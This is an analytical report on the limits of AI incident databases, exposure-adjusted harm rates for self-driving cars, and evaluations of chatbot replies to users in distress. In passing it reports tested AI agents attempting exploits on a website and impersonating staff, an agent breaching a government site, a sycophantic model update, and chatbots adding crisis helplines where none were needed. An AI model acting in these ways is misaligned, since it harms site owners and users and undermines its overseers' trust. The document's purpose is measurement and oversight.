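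Much of that difference comes from how the two records count. Mengesha and colleagues found that more than a third of the OECD's entries were hazards. The OECD's monitor also compares articles only within a rolling four-day window, so it can count a follow-up article a week later as a second incident. It also includes some things that most people wouldn't call incidents. Its entries for 9 and 10 November 2026 include a forecast that AI will eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years, Norway's limits on new data centres, and a survey of American workers whose employers had replaced them with AI and then asked them back. The monitor labels the forecast and the limits as hazards, but the survey as an incident.

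The AI Incident Database also counts each incident once, however much harm it caused. Incident 1824 is a Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims. In Incident 1825, a self-driving bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, without hurting anyone.

Many incidents are also not failures as defined here, because the AI system did what its maker intended. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) classified a random sample of 200 entries from the AI Incident Database. AI failures, meaning errors, malfunctions, declining performance or biased output, played a part in 89 of them. In another 48, somebody used AI to do harm, but it was unclear whether they misused an ordinary system or used one built to do harm.

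Some harms never become entries in incident databases. Hoffmann gives the examples of students who rely too heavily on AI and of AI companions that damage people's relationships. Neither usually happens as a single event that a journalist could report. The AI Incident Database advises readers to treat its contents as representative of "public incidents" only.

### Why the count goes up

In *TIME*, Booth (2026) reported that AI incidents in the database had risen by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. This could mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, but the number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

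recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded.

The annual count of recorded incidents can rise even if incidents per use stay the same or fall. If the count triples, people may simply be using AI three times as much. The count would also triple if they used it five times as much, each incident became 50% more likely to be recorded, and incidents per use fell by 60%, since 5 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 3.

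The share of incidents that is recorded can change a great deal without anyone noticing. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six steps. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record and pass it on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. If each step succeeds half the time, one incident in 64 is recorded. If each succeeds 60% of the time, one in 21 is, so a modest improvement at every step roughly triples the count.

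Some incidents are much more likely to be recorded than others. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American can spread online and force the company to respond publicly. A credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a country where few speak English may harm thousands without any journalist writing about it.

What gets recorded also depends on what the editors are researching. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026, compared with 108 in Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026. Judging by their titles, 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there, then worked backwards through local news coverage. Without those entries, the increase between the two periods would have been 25 instead of 40. Kosovo, which has under two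 million people, also accounts for 14 of the 25 entries about political influence, and Atherton warns against reading such clusters as shares of the world's cases.

Editors can add an incident long after it happens. One of those 148 entries is a wrongful arrest from June 2021. Totals for past years keep changing, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). The latest year is therefore less complete than earlier ones, and an apparent fall may just mean that editors haven't added all of that year's incidents yet.

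One possible correction is to divide the number of incidents by the amount of news about AI. The OECD reports that incidents have become a smaller share of AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. This allows for journalists' growing interest in AI, but it doesn't give a rate of harm per use, because the share would fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' stock prices. The OECD also describes a separate method for incidents before November 2024, so its series has a break.

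Comparing types of incident has a similar problem, since one type's share can fall simply because another type has grown. If the 111 entries in Hoffmann's sample that didn't involve AI failures doubled to 222, AI failures would drop from 45% of the sample to 29% without becoming any rarer. The same applies to the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, which sorts news reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go.

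### A test with self-driving cars

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check an incident record based on news against a better one. Every company that tests autonomous vehicles on California's public roads must report each collision to the state within ten days, and its autonomous miles every year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared the 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database from July 2014 to February 2025 with California's collision reports from January 2019 onwards.

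They compared the monthly counts directly and used them to place each month in one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The phases depend on how high the count is and whether it is rising. If press reports were a good guide to collisions, a month would usually fall in the same phase in both records.

| Comparison of press-based incidents with reported collisions | Result |
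|---|---|
| Correlation between monthly counts | 0.123 |
| Highest correlation after shifting one series by up to six months | 0.199, with press reports two months later |
| Months in the same phase | 15.3% |
| Months expected in the same phase by chance | 9.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.062 |

None of the correlations was statistically significant. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement. Observed agreement was 15.3% and agreement expected by chance was 9.7%, so kappa is (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7), or 0.062. The researchers also searched each record for points where its average level changed. They found five in the collision record, but only two of them appeared in the press-based record.

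The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, although January 2019 to February 2025 is 74. The phase results seem to use 85, since 15.3% of 85 is 13 months. If the 11 extra months were all mismatches, the true agreement would be 13 out of 74, or 17.6%, which is still poor.

The two records were bound to disagree in 46 of the months. The press-based record had no incidents in those months, which put them in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". California had collisions in every month, so none of its months could be in that phase. In the other 39 months, the two records agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance.

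Small numbers also weaken the correlation. The press-based record never has more than four incidents in a month, while the collision record has as many as 22. If California averaged nine collisions a month with a standard deviation of five, and each collision had the same 8% chance of press coverage, luck alone would reduce the correlation between the two series to about 0.44. The actual correlation is much lower, so luck is unlikely to be the only cause.

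Another reason is that the two records cover different things. The press-based record includes incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas that a human driver was supposed to supervise. The researchers rated only three of its 75 incidents as "substantial". One involved the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, and another concerned allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Neither would appear in California's collision reports. The test shows that this collection of news reports is a poor guide to collisions in California, but a more carefully chosen set of reports might do better.

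News coverage and collisions diverged most clearly for the robotaxi company Cruise, which suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in California's records then fell almost to zero. In the press-based record, however, the average level of incidents was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which the researchers attribute to a surge in media coverage. The increase could easily have arisen by chance, but the press-based record still gave no sign that the suspension had worked.

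Abraham and colleagues also divided the number of press-based incidents by the miles that autonomous cars drove in California between December 2020 and November 2024. They found 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The raw count was flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. The researchers suggest that more driving, rather than increasing risk, accounts for the number of incidents.

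The evidence for a decline is weak. Over four years, that slope would halve the rate from about 2.2 to 1.1 incidents per million miles. But the *p*-value is 0.274, so a slope at least this steep would appear more than a quarter of the time if the true rate weren't changing. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change over the four years runs from a fall of about three incidents per million miles to a rise of almost one. The calculation also divides incidents from several places by miles from California alone.

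The researchers argue that experts can learn more from the database than a statistical model can. They removed the Tesla incidents and those outside California, read the remaining reports, and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's first in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. This is a sensible use of the database, but they chose the turning points themselves instead of asking a panel of experts who didn't already know the history. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect changes in miles driven. They acknowledge that the method identifies changes in deployment rather than in underlying risk. It can't test whether the failure rate is changing, because it assumes that the rate doesn't get worse.

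### Crashes per mile

Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles anywhere in the country. These include crashes that set off an airbag, require a tow truck, involve a pedestrian or cyclist, or put someone in hospital. Mengesha and colleagues used these reports to estimate a national crash rate:

| Year | Reported crashes | Estimated miles | Crashes per million miles |
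|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 537 | 57 million | 9.4 |
| 2025 | 1,021 | 187 million | 5.4 |

The number of crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell by 42% because miles driven more than tripled. The crash figures come from mandatory reports, although two companies can report the same crash. The mileage figures are less certain. An industry association's estimates stop in May 2025, so the researchers extended them using figures from Waymo, the largest operator, which announced its 100 millionth autonomous mile in July 2025 and its 200 millionth in February 2026. They had to guess Waymo's share of all autonomous miles, so they averaged its 49% share of the miles up to May 2025 and its 68% share of the crash reports.

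Estimating Waymo's share of miles from its share of crashes assumes that its cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's, which may not be true. If Waymo drove 49% of the miles, the 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and if it drove 68%, about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the finding that the rate fell doesn't depend on this assumption.

Taken at face value, the two shares mean that Waymo reports about 2.2 times as many crashes per mile as other companies. This doesn't show that its cars are less safe, because Waymo may drive more in busy cities or report crashes more thoroughly, and the two shares may not cover the same period. Comparing two chatbots with different users is difficult in the same way.

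These crash rates don't show whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, because they count different events. Abraham and colleagues give a US figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The rate of 1.67 press-reported incidents per million miles would make self-driving cars look slightly safer than people, while the rate of 5.4 crashes in the federal reports would make them look more than twice as dangerous. Newspapers don't cover most minor crashes, and people often settle a scrape without calling the police, but a self-driving car company may have to report it.

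A fair comparison would use the same kind of crash on similar roads in the same cities. Crashes that set off an airbag would be a better measure than all reported crashes, because an airbag goes off whether or not anyone decides to report the crash.

### Separating harm from use

The crash estimate is an example of a general method that Mengesha and colleagues propose. The method begins with a *monitoring question*, which specifies the subjects, opportunity for harm, harmful events and period. For self-driving cars, the question is how many incidents involving injury or property damage occur per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year. Answering it requires separate estimates of total harm and total exposure for two periods.

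The best source for either estimate is a direct measurement, such as mandatory crash reports. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources, as with Waymo's mileage, or asks experts for a plausible range. Under this method, the analyst abandons the estimate if that range spans more than a factor of 100. Incident databases provide a minimum for harm, since at least as much harm occurred as was recorded.

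The direction of the two trends then determines the category:

| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

If the evidence can't establish one of the trends, the question is *unclassifiable*. One of the paper's examples is data breaches that AI-enabled cyberattacks cause at large financial firms. No public source records how many breaches involved AI, so no one can compare the number from year to year.

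Comparing two periods cancels out any constant bias in the records. If a database captures 5% of incidents in both years, a doubling of its count means that incidents have doubled. If instead its share rises from 5% to 10%, the same doubling means that incidents haven't increased. An analyst therefore needs some reason to believe that the share of incidents a source records hasn't changed, though not the share itself. A legal duty to report incidents under a fixed definition provides such a reason, but news coverage doesn't, as Cruise's suspension illustrates.

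The method also produces a probability for each category. The analyst chooses an uncertainty factor for each estimate. A factor of 1.5, for example, means the analyst is 95% sure that the true value lies between two thirds and one and a half times the estimate. With factors of 1.1 for crashes and 1.5 for miles, the probability that self-driving cars are in the "mitigating" category is 91%, and the probability that the crash rate actually rose is about 3.5%. The precision of these figures is somewhat misleading, because the factors are rough guesses. If the factor for miles were 2, the probability that the crash rate rose would be 14%.

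People can disagree even about which incidents to count. When three people judged whether autonomous-vehicle entries in the database matched a monitoring question, the average kappa between them was only 0.56.

The categories don't measure how much harm there is. For example, reported crashes rose by nearly 500 in a year classed as "mitigating". Someone deciding whether to get into a self-driving car needs the crash rate, but a hospital planning its emergency department needs the number of crashes. Someone deciding whether to allow the cars would also need to know how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles.

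### What individual cases are good for

Incident reports are much better at showing how harm happens than how often. From its study of the AI Incident Database, Hoffmann identifies six mechanisms:

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Somebody builds the system to do harm | Apps that create fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | A user turns an ordinary system to harmful ends | Forum users cloning celebrities' voices for hateful messages |
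| Attack | Somebody subverts the system | Prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safeguards |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, malfunctions or is biased | An algorithm that miscalculated disabled people's home care in Arkansas |
| Failure of human oversight | The people in charge don't notice or correct an error | Staff who accepted a faulty accusation of cheating |
| Integration harm | A system that works as intended harms the setting around it | Gunshot detectors that took up police time |

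Each mechanism needs a different response, and several can operate in the same incident. Better testing might have caught the error in Arkansas, but it wouldn't stop someone from misusing a voice generator that works as intended. A few well-described cases can show that a mechanism exists and how it works, which is often enough to choose between responses.

Several detailed reports together can also show a shared cause. In late October 2026, AI agents that the company Trajectory Labs was testing attempted exploits on the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff, according to an entry in the AI Incident Database. The cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic described earlier in the year also happened during evaluations with access to the real internet. Testers can conclude from these reports, without knowing a failure rate, that they should check their agents'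 internet access.

Some causes don't show up in any single case. The testing company ETS used voice recognition software to catch people who sat an English test for others. Immigrants to the United Kingdom could take the test to prove their English. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, but they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government cancelled visas as a result. A reviewer listening to one recording could easily believe that the software had caught a cheat, but anyone who looked at the overall percentage would have known that something was wrong.

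The gunshot detectors are an even clearer example. After Chicago's police introduced them in 2016, the system sent officers out about 70 times a day, and officers became slower to respond to emergency calls. Officers arrive late for many reasons, so nobody could confidently trace any one delay to the detectors. Researchers found this population-level cause by comparing response times before and after the change.

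A rate estimated from a few cases is also very uncertain, even when the exposure is known. The bus in Toyooka hit the wall on 9 November 2026, the day its service began. With a single event, a standard 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. The bus's true crash rate could therefore be as low as one every 40 days or higher than five a day. According to the city, the bus detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved to avoid it and hit the wall. This account is more useful as a description of what happened, because it gives engineers a specific manoeuvre to investigate.

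*Fortune* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. The failure rate depends on how many runs the agents had carried out. It would be one in about 53,000 for a million runs, or one in about 53 million for a billion. Even if OpenAI published the number of runs, the resulting rate would be a minimum, since it would leave out misbehaviour that the company didn't notice or didn't publish.

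### What the law makes companies report

Reporting laws can make records more complete. They can also keep the share of incidents recorded fairly stable from year to year, which matters more for measuring trends. Calculating a rate also requires data on exposure, which most of these laws don't require companies to report.

| Rule | What companies must report | Does it require exposure? |
|---|---|---|
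| California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles | Every collision, and autonomous miles | Yes |
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | Certain crashes of automated vehicles | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks | No |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control at a few leading developers | No |
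| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | No |

The three AI laws also make little of this information public. According to Mengesha and colleagues, writing in May 2026, reports under Article 73 go to national authorities and those under Article 55 go to the EU's AI Office, and nobody is required to combine or publish them. The EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. The Californian and New York laws don't require public disclosure either. They cover events so rare that even a complete public record would contain few of them, and they normally wouldn't cover a chatbot that agreed with a despairing user.

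Another part of the EU's law might eventually produce a denominator. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and a code of practice contains a similar provision for the companies behind the riskiest general-purpose models. The companies have to collect and analyse relevant data, which could include how much people use a system. But neither document sets out a method, so two companies could satisfy the rules with figures that aren't comparable.

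Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific reporting duties outside the EU, California and New York, but Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also list China and South Korea. The Chinese rule requires companies to report illegal content to the government, so the disagreement may partly be about what counts as an incident. More recently, Australia's prime minister announced an AI safety regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June 2026. According to the OECD, the regulator will require companies to report incidents quickly.

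Stricter penalties may not improve incident records. Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that few systems both punish those responsible and help everyone learn from mistakes, because people are reluctant to report errors that might get them fined. American aviation separates these two functions by sending voluntary reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can keep the reporter anonymous. If an AI reporting system won people's trust in the same way, the number of reports would rise even if failures stayed the same, and regulators would have to avoid mistaking that rise for growing danger.

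Even a legal duty to report exposure wouldn't reveal failures that nobody notices. One way to find them is to examine a random sample of use, whether or not anyone has complained. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations did this, and hardly any of the severe cases it found would have reached a public database. Yet a failure that happens once in 100 million conversations has only about a 1.5% chance of appearing in a sample of that size. For failures that rare, a report from someone who happened to notice may be the only evidence.

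## Which measures reduced harmful chatbot replies to users in distress?

Most of what the public knows about chatbots and people in distress comes from accounts of individual deaths. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that it was responsible. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A California court has since combined several such cases into one proceeding. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asked people to reserve judgement until the facts emerge in court.

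A court deciding whether a product caused a particular death needs a case-level explanation. It will look at what one person wrote, what the chatbot replied and who else knew. Usage data measure how common signs of distress are among all users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. At that number, the first group would be about 1.2 million people and the second about 560,000.

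ChatGPT has so many users that some will die by suicide whatever it does. At a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, for example, 80,000 of its 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Some of those people would have confided in it. Their transcripts might contain serious failures, and a court might find that one of these contributed to a death. But we can't tell from the number of lawsuits whether such failures are becoming more or less common.

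According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and for a time the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

### OpenAI's before-and-after figures

In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians. To measure the results, the company estimated how often replies in live traffic fell short of the behaviour it wanted, asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge more than 1,800 replies, and ran automated tests on difficult conversations.

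| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in undesired replies in live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test score, August version of GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated test score, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |

The automated scores give the share of replies that met OpenAI's standard, and they imply that undesired replies fell by 89%, 61% and 94%. For psychosis and mania, the same update therefore reduced undesired replies by 89%, 65% or 39%, depending on the measurement method.

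One reason is that the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two methods compared it with the August version of GPT-5.

OpenAI built the automated tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which tends to exaggerate progress. For example, a model that gives a bad reply one time in ten, purely by chance, would score 0% on a set of conversations in which it had just failed, but about 90% if it tried them again. Scoring fresh replies from the old model would remove this effect, but a test built around that model's weaknesses would still favor its successor.

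The clinicians' figures, by contrast, may understate the improvement, because they agreed with each other on only 71–77% of replies. Suppose each rating is wrong 15% of the time, at random, which would make two clinicians agree on about 74% of replies. If the true share of undesired replies fell from 40% to 10%, the clinicians would record a fall from 43% to 22%, which is a 49% reduction instead of the true 75%. Some of the disagreement, though, is probably about what a good reply is, and more careful rating wouldn't remove it.

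Live traffic comes closest to what users experience, but conversations involving distress are so rare that small changes in how OpenAI detects them can greatly alter the results. The company warns that its estimates may change materially. If its detector misses people who hint at their distress, the 65% fall applies only to those who express it more explicitly.

OpenAI published its own figures, and Raicu quotes Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects there, as warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Some outside evidence is consistent with OpenAI's. An MIT laboratory found the new model significantly better in simulated mental health crises, according to an article on the MIT Media Lab website. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes simulations in which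 users gave indirect, culturally specific signs of suicide risk. GPT-4o referred to the risk in 8.3% of its replies and GPT-5 in 41.7%. The share of replies that missed the risk therefore fell by 36%, which is close to the clinicians' estimates, though GPT-5 still missed it in most replies.

OpenAI's update therefore very probably reduced undesired replies to people who made their distress clear, perhaps by two fifths to four fifths. If it cut the rate of such replies by 65% and that reduction has lasted, growth in use has not cancelled it out. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026, a quarter more than the 800 million of the previous autumn. If the share of users in distress stayed the same, the number of undesired replies would be 1.25 × 0.35, or 44%, of what it was before the update.

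Anthropic reported a similar improvement, cited by Peart and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1, so undesired responses fell by 68%. ChatGPT scored 91% on its maker's test, but this doesn't show that Claude was worse. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together, points out that the industry has not agreed on how to identify suicidal thoughts or what an appropriate reply is.

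### When people don't say it all at once

Peart and colleagues tested how a model responds when signs of distress emerge gradually. With three experienced mental health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, a user spends 21 turns asking for help with everyday tasks, such as cooking or replying to a friend, and mentions five worrying details. None is a crisis by itself, but together they should cause concern. The researchers either put all five in the last message or spread them through the conversation, then compared the model's final reply with what the support workers thought it should do.

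| Models | Met the standard with the details together | Met the standard with the details spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

GPT-5.5 is newer than the model that scored 91% on OpenAI's suicide and self-harm test. The two results are compatible, because the support workers sometimes expected a model to interrupt an ordinary task over problems much less serious than suicidal intent. Together, they suggest that a company can greatly improve replies to obvious distress and still miss nearly all the distress that people reveal gradually.

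A chatbot can also respond well at first and fail later in the conversation. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then refused every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. All 17 chatbots recommended help, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. They differed widely in how long they persisted after the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals.

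In all five chatbots for which an older and a newer version could be compared, the newer one stopped urging users to seek help sooner. For OpenAI's two, the average number of user refusals before the chatbot stopped fell by about half. Nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be, so this may not be a decline in safety. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral but hardly ever asked about safety once the user had changed the subject. Only 2% of the replies that urged users to seek help asked what was stopping them.

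Claude models did best when Peart and colleagues spread out the signs of distress, but were among the worst when Nepal and colleagues counted repeated referrals. Chatbot safety rankings therefore depend heavily on which behaviour the tester counts. Whether a chatbot gives a first referral is now a poor measure, because nearly every chatbot does.

### Is retraining a population strategy?

OpenAI made several changes at around the same time. Sorting them by who receives them gives a fairly clean division:

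| Measure | Who receives it | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the default model | Everyone who uses that model | Population |
| Reminders to take a break | Anyone in a long session | Mostly population |
| Rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models | People whose conversations a detector flags | High-risk |
| Parental controls and alerts | Teenagers with accounts linked to a parent's | High-risk |
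| Age prediction | People whom the system takes to be under 18 | High-risk |
| Alerts to a trusted contact | Adults who have named one | High-risk |
| A ban on minors | Everyone the company identifies as under 18 | High-risk |

Retraining is harder to classify if one looks at who benefits. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Someone asking for a pasta recipe had practically no chance of receiving a harmful reply about suicide even before the update. The new model reaches everybody, but it mainly lowers the upper end of the risk distribution, as a high-risk strategy does. Adding folic acid to flour is similar, since everyone eats the bread but the main purpose is to prevent birth defects in a small number of pregnancies.

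Retraining reaches users without anyone having to link an account, give their true age or trigger a separate detector. However, the model itself still has to detect distress. The models that Peart and colleagues tested were given the worrying details and mostly carried on with the task.

Retraining can also make replies worse for people who don't benefit from it. Nepal and colleagues mention recent work arguing that safety training makes chatbots offer crisis resources where they don't belong. Out of a million messages, about 500 would contain signs of suicidal thoughts. If the retrained model needlessly added a helpline number to 0.1% of its replies to the other messages, it would do so about 1,000 times. OpenAI's reported reductions are for sensitive conversations, so they don't measure this problem.

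Other changes to the model are population strategies in the full sense. Training a model to flatter people less affects many ordinary conversations, as OpenAI found when it withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Discouraging emotional reliance may also have a fairly broad effect, since a lonely person can become attached to a chatbot without ever being in crisis.

The figures don't show how much each measure contributed. OpenAI attributes the 65% fall in undesired replies about suicide and self-harm to the improved model and additional safeguards together. Retraining must account for some of the improvement, because the new model also did better in tests that compared models directly. An experiment could measure the effect of rerouting by sending a random half of flagged conversations to the safer model and comparing the replies in the two halves.

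### Do age prediction and distress detection work?

ChatGPT estimates whether users are under 18 from signals such as account age, the times of day when they are active, usage patterns and any stated age, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety*. Adults mistaken for minors can prove their age with a selfie, The Decoder reports. In August 2026 OpenAI combined its protections in ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says users will get this version automatically if the system estimates that they are under 18 or they state an age between 13 and 17.

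The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tested this with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. In its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, ChatGPT never moved testers registered as adults to the teen version over many days of use, even when they said they were 13 and it acknowledged this. The system may need a longer history to estimate someone's age, in which case tests on new accounts would understate how well it works. But creating a new account is also the easiest way for a teenager to get around the restrictions.

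Parental alerts had a similar weakness. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alerts arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is. After the launch, ChatGPT also failed to refer users to crisis services in more than one in four of the cases where the testers thought a referral was necessary.

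OpenAI disputes the findings, saying the testing did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Either way, the tests can't measure the system's error rate among real teenagers. OpenAI would have to publish how many under-18s its age prediction misses and how many adults it wrongly flags. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) lists the safeguards but not these figures.

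These error rates limit what a ban could achieve. The institute wants OpenAI to keep everyone under 18 off ChatGPT until it is safer. If minors receive 15% of all harmful replies about suicide and age prediction finds 60% of them, a ban would prevent at most 9% of harmful replies, compared with OpenAI's estimated 65% from the retrained model and its accompanying safeguards. It would also take the chatbot away from teenagers who use it for schoolwork. Mengesha and colleagues observe that most high-profile suicides allegedly involving a chatbot are of teenagers. This doesn't show that 15% is too low, because journalists and lawyers may be more likely to take up a teenager's death. Someone who gives extra weight to harm to children could still reasonably favour a ban, even if it prevents fewer harmful replies in total.

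There is less evidence on systems that detect distress, and OpenAI's October figures don't include the share of people in crisis that its system finds. The company acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of these people, as with any test for a rare condition. OpenAI also uses human reviewers, but the very small team that reads the most disturbing messages cannot keep up, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

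Even professionals who meet people face to face often fail to identify those at greatest risk. Peart and colleagues cite a British analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. Some people share more of their private thoughts with a chatbot than with a clinician, but the chatbot would have to judge risk far better than clinicians do for a strategy that targets high-risk users to prevent most deaths.

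### The American estimate for 2024 and 2025

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the number of American conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in which an AI system encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

They first estimated how many people in the United States used chatbots each week, using OpenAI's user numbers, the American share of its users and its share of web traffic to chatbots. This number rose from an estimated 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these people had a relevant conversation each week, as OpenAI had estimated for ChatGPT. Then they applied the share of undesired replies in OpenAI's tests, which was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

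| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | three times as many |
| Undesired outcomes | 2.4 million | 4 million | up 67% |
| Undesired outcomes per conversation | 60% | 33% | down 44% |

This is "mitigating" in their classification because exposure rose while harm per use fell. They gave that category a weight of only 58.6%, with 9.8% for "escalating" and the rest for "unclassifiable".

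The 60% is the weakest number. It comes from conversations that OpenAI chose because its models were likely to fail in them, and the company states that such error rates don't represent normal traffic. In its later documentation for GPT-5.1, OpenAI describes these tests as closer to a "worst case", typically very long conversations containing bad replies from older models. An undesired reply is also any reply that doesn't fully meet OpenAI's standard, a much lower threshold than encouraging suicide or failing to discourage it. The 4 million is therefore not a credible count of conversations in which a chatbot did either.

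The trends could still be right, because comparing two years cancels out any constant error. What matters is whether the rates are wrong by the same factor in both years. The next table changes one assumption at a time, using a steady increase in users during 2025:

| Changed assumption | Outcomes per conversation | Total outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | down 44% | up 67% |
| All error rates are ten times too high | down 44% | up 67% |
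| From August 2025, undesired replies fell by 52%, as clinicians judged | down 29% | up about 110% |
| Other companies, with 40% of use, did not improve | down 27% | up about 120% |
| Models in 2024 had an error rate of 33% | no change | up 200% |

The last row describes a real possibility, because OpenAI published no comparable figures for the models before GPT-4o, and Mengesha and colleagues had to extend GPT-4o's rate back to January 2024. The row for other companies also matters, because the six models that Peart and colleagues tested differed widely.

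The total rises in every row because use grew so quickly. This rise assumes that a constant 0.15% of users had relevant conversations, but it is more likely to hold than the exact rates are, since that share would have had to fall a great deal to offset a tripling in use. The fall in harm per conversation is less certain and isn't an independent finding, because it follows directly from the error rates that the researchers took from OpenAI.

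Annual totals also don't show the estimated fall in undesired outcomes in the second half of 2025. On the original assumptions, there were about 31,000 a week in January 2024, nearly 150,000 in July 2025 and about 29,000 in December 2025, when there were seven times as many users as at the start. Total harm rose by 67% between the two years as wholes, but the weekly total would have dropped sharply in August 2025 and again in October, when the assumed share of undesired replies fell. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period. If the clinicians' 52% is closer to the truth, the December figure would be about 105,000 a week, well below July's but still more than three times that of January 2024.

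### Do better replies prevent deaths?

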